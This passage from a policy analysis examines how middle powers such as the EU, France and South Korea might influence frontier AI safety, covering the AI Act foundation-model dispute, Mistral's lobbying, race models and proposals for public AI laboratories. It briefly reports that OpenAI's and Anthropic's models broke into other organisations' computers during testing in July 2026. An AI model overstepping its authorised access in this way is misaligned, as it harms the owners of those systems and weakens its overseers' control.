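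Government purchasing would pay for part of this. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction a year, and Brookings recommends that governments commit a fixed share of spending in fields such as telecommunications and defence to products from the coalition. Companies could then borrow against guaranteed orders, as Airbus did. Brookings contrasts this approach with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards but had little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product.

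Brookings expects Washington to resist, perhaps by attaching conditions to GPU licences, tightening cloud contracts or using security ties to discourage members. It still advises the coalition not to use lithography or memory to apply pressure, and hopes that mutual dependence will make both sides cautious. This is probably good advice for keeping access to American technology. It is less useful to a government that wants to change how American developers work, because the coalition would have ruled out its strongest threat in advance.

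A country could instead align itself closely with the United States and accept the dependence, which is one of Chatham House's four strategies for middle powers. This would be quick and fairly cheap, but Chatham House warns that a junior partner may have to adopt the larger power's standards and regulations even when it disagrees with them. That is a major drawback for a government that wants to influence safety norms.

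*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. On this view, the EU should spend on getting hospitals, factories and public offices to use the best models available, wherever they come from. Higher productivity would make the EU richer and therefore a more important market.

Forethought notes that the more middle powers use frontier AI, the more developers lose by cutting them off. But the EU would lose more too. Suppose, in the bargaining example, that heavier use raised the American loss from a model ban from 20 to 30 and the European loss from 60 to 90. A US government that weighed its own losses would be less likely to impose a ban, but a ban imposed anyway would hurt the EU more. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht considers economic ties sufficient leverage only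 while AI remains mainly a civilian technology. If governments come to treat it as a military one, middle powers will need another kind of leverage.

Leicht also thinks middle powers can't gain influence over frontier development by aiming for it directly. They might regain it if pursuing their own national interests first made them strong enough to be "a real third center of gravity". Domestic chips could be part of such a strategy, but Leicht generally prefers that countries import frontier AI and bargain for secure access, because spending on a weaker domestic substitute can leave them further behind.

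This argument is persuasive about the limits of rules without power behind them, but it may overstate how much power is needed. The AI Office got answers from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and the British institute helped improve their safeguards, although neither the EU nor Britain was a third centre of gravity. Strength probably matters more for demands that would cost developers a lot. Leicht concedes that building that strength could make governments less interested in safety regulation in the short run.

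## Would a middle power with its own frontier developers want stricter safety rules?

In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove its binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. France and Germany each had a young company that hoped to compete with OpenAI. The dispute is the best-documented case of governments with a domestic AI industry asking for a weaker safety law.

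### The dispute over foundation models

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for binding duties on foundation models, and by October negotiators were leaning towards stricter rules for the most powerful ones. Germany, France and Italy then circulated a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish a standard description of each model's abilities and limits, and companies that signed a code would have to follow it. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the plan would not impose sanctions at first.

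The French, German and Italian governments argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications and not "the technology as such" (quoted in BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation*). Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of France's Mistral, made the same argument that month in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023). He compared a foundation model to the programming language C, which governments allow even though they ban malware written in it.

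The comparison between AI models and programming languages looks weaker after the break-ins of July 2026. A programming language doesn't do anything until somebody writes a program in it, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' computers during the developers' own tests. A law that covered only customers' applications would not have applied to those break-ins.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha both had good access to their governments. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and campaigned against the Parliament's text. Germany's Aleph Alpha had just announced an investment round of about $500 million, which the economy minister publicly welcomed. Observers at the time attributed the joint paper largely to pressure from the two companies. AI experts wrote to the German government warning against dropping the rules.

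Lobbying doesn't explain everything. Italy had no company as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha, but it signed the paper too. The three governments also rejected a code binding only on the largest providers, which were mainly American, although it would have protected European developers more directly. The Decoder reports that they feared such a code would make customers trust smaller European providers less.

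The governments lost on the main point, because the text that negotiators agreed in December 2023 kept binding duties for these models, backed by fines. They did win some concessions, including a voluntary code of practice and exemptions from some duties for open-source models that did not pose systemic risk. At the time, probably only OpenAI and Google had models above the compute threshold, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha escaped the strictest rules at first.

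France held out longest but accepted the text in February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had lobbied as Europe's independent alternative while it was negotiating with Microsoft. Later that year, Aleph Alpha, which the German government had spent political effort protecting, stopped competing to build the largest models.

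The EU's structure limited the two companies' influence, because the Parliament and 24 other governments also had a say. A middle power that legislates alone, such as Canada or Japan, would have no such check on a favoured company.

### What Mistral has asked for since

In July 2025, Mistral and other European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, covering both the duties for general-purpose models and the rules for high-risk systems. Mistral was still willing to follow the rules, and within weeks it signed the Code of Practice, including its safety chapter.

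Mistral AI took a similar position in a playbook for European AI policy it published in April 2026. It asked the EU to define the systemic-risk thresholds more clearly, merge overlapping paperwork, and create a single platform where companies would report incidents on standard forms. The platform might even help safety, since officials could spot patterns more easily. Mistral also proposed that no new rule apply until the standards and guidelines for it were ready. This would be worse for safety, because standards bodies are slow and companies could gain years of delay without anyone voting for it.

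Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, became more combative as American developers began to call for limits. In June 2026 he accused them of "marketing of fear" and of wanting regulation to keep competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to improve their models more slowly and asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could work together on safety. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral replied that some established companies were pushing for rules "designed to favour them over competitors". The head of Germany's AI industry association called the debate irrelevant to European firms, which first had to catch up.

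Later that month Mensch called the American debate "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors. The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that Mistral has no plans to slow down. But Mensch agreed that companies need systems to contain AI agents, because agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". Mistral provides its business customers with tools to monitor agents, so this safety measure suits it commercially.

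European developers tend to object more to limits on how fast they can develop AI than to inspection. Clément Delangue, who runs the French-American company Hugging Face, said it was time to accelerate but supported Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. In November, Mistral and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call, which provided for some outside testing but no slowdown.

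Whether a developer is ahead or behind may explain these positions better than its nationality. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that, on the same day in early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on AI. A general slowdown hurts leading companies less than those behind, which have more reason to fear being stuck there. Either side could be right about the danger and still be arguing from self-interest. A middle power's developer would almost certainly start from behind, so its government should expect to hear arguments like Mistral's rather than Anthropic's.

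### Do governments follow their developers?

The French government supports Mistral, and the French armed forces are a customer. The government also holds an indirect stake in the company, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), though Mistral's CEO, Mensch, insists that support for AI crosses party lines. Mistral earns about 30% of its sales in France and 75% in Europe as a whole, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*.

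French ministers sometimes make similar arguments to the company's. Responding to Amodei's proposal, the finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the leaders wanted everyone behind them to slow down "so they can stay in first place". Germany's digital ministry said stopping AI development was unrealistic, given Europe's need for digital sovereignty.

Three days after that report, 22 leaders from around the world asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. The first list of names, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), included Germany's chancellor and the president of the European Commission, but nobody from France or Italy. France then hosted the Paris Call in November. The table compares the published lists for the two declarations.

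| Government | Domestic model developer | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | No | Yes |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs | Yes | No |
| Italy | Domyn | No | No |
| Canada | Cohere | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | None comparable | Yes | Yes |
| Norway | None comparable | Yes | Yes |

The two governments without a comparable developer signed both, which fits the idea that a domestic industry makes governments more cautious about safety rules. But Canada, which has one, also signed both, and the Italian developer Domyn signed the Paris Call although the Italian government did not. France may have stayed out of the September call only because it was preparing its own declaration, which mentions that call with approval. In November President Macron praised Mistral and said that AI needs checking just as toys do, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus.

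The wording of the Paris Call suits developers such as Mistral that publish their models' weights. The version on Government.nl acknowledges the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but says governments and companies should address it while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development". It is not publicly known whether Mistral asked for that phrase.

South Korea has combined support for its developers with a safety law that hardly affects them. The government pays several companies to build national models. The safety duties in its AI law, in force since January 2026, apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the EU's threshold and more than any Korean model had used. The maximum fine is about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

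These cases suggest that governments with a domestic developer still accept safety rules, but try to keep them from slowing that developer down. The evidence is thin, consisting of one legislative dispute, a few companies, two non-binding declarations and a Korean law with tiny fines. No middle power has ever had a frontier developer under its own control, so nobody has observed what such a government would ask for.

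### Would another competitor make AI less safe?

Some safety advocates have been reluctant to support European frontier models because they fear adding another company to the race. Leicht calls this the "bad reason" to oppose such projects, and thinks a sound one is that they may waste money. The fear rests on the premises that the newcomer would be a real rival, that more rivals put more pressure on developers to hurry, and that developers in a hurry take fewer precautions.

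Mistral doesn't yet satisfy the first premise. It is spending about €1 billion on research and development in 2026, while Leicht's allied frontier project would cost $125 billion a year. RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism* (2026) reports that Mistral plans to have 1 gigawatt of computing power by 2030, a fifth or less of what Leicht's project would need. Mensch nevertheless says the American lead is "not extremely large" and expects Mistral's next generation of models to narrow it considerably.

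Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed the other two premises mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses how much caution to take. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's caution determines the chance of a disaster. For example, a team with skill 10 and caution 3 scores 7 and loses to a team with skill 8 and no caution. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill for winning.

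In this model, a trailing team can win only if recklessness makes up for its lack of skill, which is doubtful for today's developers. If a company is nine months behind and safety testing takes one month, skipping the tests still leaves it eight months behind. The model also assumes that finishing first is worth much more than finishing second, which may be true for military uses but is less obvious for office software.

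Developers do sometimes hold back models despite competition. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra with rivals close behind, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. But CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) argues that such restraint lasts only until somebody else builds the same thing. In about two years, AI agents' success rate on one set of cybersecurity tasks rose from 5% to 96%, excluding Mythos. Even if nobody were rushing, a European developer that reached the frontier and published its model's weights, as Mistral often does, would leave defenders less time to prepare before criminals had the same tools.

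Whether a trailing developer affects the leaders depends on who agrees to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American leader is two months ahead of its closest American rival, six months ahead of a Chinese developer and nine months ahead of a European one. On its own, the leader can delay a model by two months before losing first place. If the two American companies wait together, they have six months before the Chinese developer catches up. The European company makes no difference in either case. If the Chinese developer also agreed to wait, all three would have nine months before the European company caught up with the leader.

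If the European developer were four months behind the leader, the two American companies could wait together for only four months instead of six. The objection to a European competitor therefore gets stronger the more the competitor succeeds.

One reply is that a developer's home government could order it to join the pause. The EU would have more power over Mistral than over OpenAI, because it could inspect Mistral's offices and training sites, and Mistral could hardly leave a market that provides three-quarters of its sales. An American government trying to negotiate a pause might prefer a European competitor under firm legal control to one that no government could stop.

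A government with the power to stop a company may not be willing to use it. If the French state stopped Mistral, it would be acting against its own investment and a supplier to its army. In May 2026 Mensch answered Pope Leo's criticism of military AI by saying that Europe needs its own capabilities as long as its adversaries have theirs. A government that accepts this argument has its own reason to hurry. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, also reports Mensch's warning that Europe will get "leftovers" if it gives up on frontier AI. On that view, a government that ordered a pause would be harming its own country.

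Another reply is that governments write better rules when they have first-hand knowledge of frontier development. This is partly right, since engineers who train models know which tests are informative and which are only paperwork. But Britain acquired much of this knowledge by hiring researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without owning a frontier company. A domestic developer's advice also reflects its own interests, as Mistral's comparison of AI models to the programming language C did in 2023.

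Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is more optimistic, arguing that AI is likelier to be safe if many democratic countries shape its development. The foundation presents this as a reason to fund research, with about $10 million in grants, rather than as a finding. Most of the roles it lists for middle powers, such as evaluating models, supplying chips and helping to verify agreements, don't require a frontier developer.

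### A public laboratory with a safety mandate

Some researchers propose that governments build frontier AI together to avoid the conflict between profit and safety. Their proposals differ in how much competition they would allow.

The most ambitious proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. Its member states would fund it, share its benefits and ban the development of the most advanced AI everywhere else. This would remove the pressure to race, but only if the United States and China agreed to shut down their own developers' most advanced work. Middle powers would need enormous influence to secure that agreement, and the consortium was supposed to be their source of influence.

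Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, suggested in the *Journal of Democracy* the same year that democracies support a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries. The laboratories would study how to make powerful AI safe and how to defend against dangerous systems built elsewhere. Having several would make it harder for one government or company to misuse the results. But because others would continue building frontier AI, the laboratories would have to keep up well enough to understand it.

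In Europe the usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI" to build trustworthy general-purpose AI, which would cost more than €30 billion over three years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has also used the comparison. In November 2025 the Commission launched a much smaller pilot programme, with €107 million to help scientists use AI.

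At CERN, each member state has one vote on the governing council, but contributions depend on national income. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory could copy the voting rule, though Germany might not want to pay the most and have only as many votes as Malta. Publishing everything would be reckless if the results included the weights of a dangerous model, and governments that buy AI for their armies might not accept the ban on military work.

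OpenAI is a closer precedent than CERN for what competition does to a safety mandate, because CERN has never had to hold back a product while a competitor sold one. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and it promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. When the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company depended on people and money that could go elsewhere.

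A public laboratory could protect its mandate better in some ways. Governments could write the mandate into a treaty that they could change only unanimously, and let an independent safety board stop a training run or a release. They could also commit ten years of funding in advance, so that the laboratory would not need to sell anything to survive.

Members of a joint AI project could still move their funding elsewhere. If the project's safety board stopped a model for six months while American companies released better ones, a minister whose voters were asking what they had paid for could give the next contribution to a national company. France, for example, could fund Mistral, whereas a government that leaves CERN has no rival particle collider to invest in.

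The mandate would be easier to keep if the laboratory's work didn't depend on being first. It could build evaluations, study how to contain agents, or check whether developers were keeping an agreement. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, works on AI designed to be safe rather than on winning the race. Stanciuc lists it among the research groups supporting the Paris Call. Such a laboratory would need substantial compute, but far less than a frontier developer, and it could run on bought chips.
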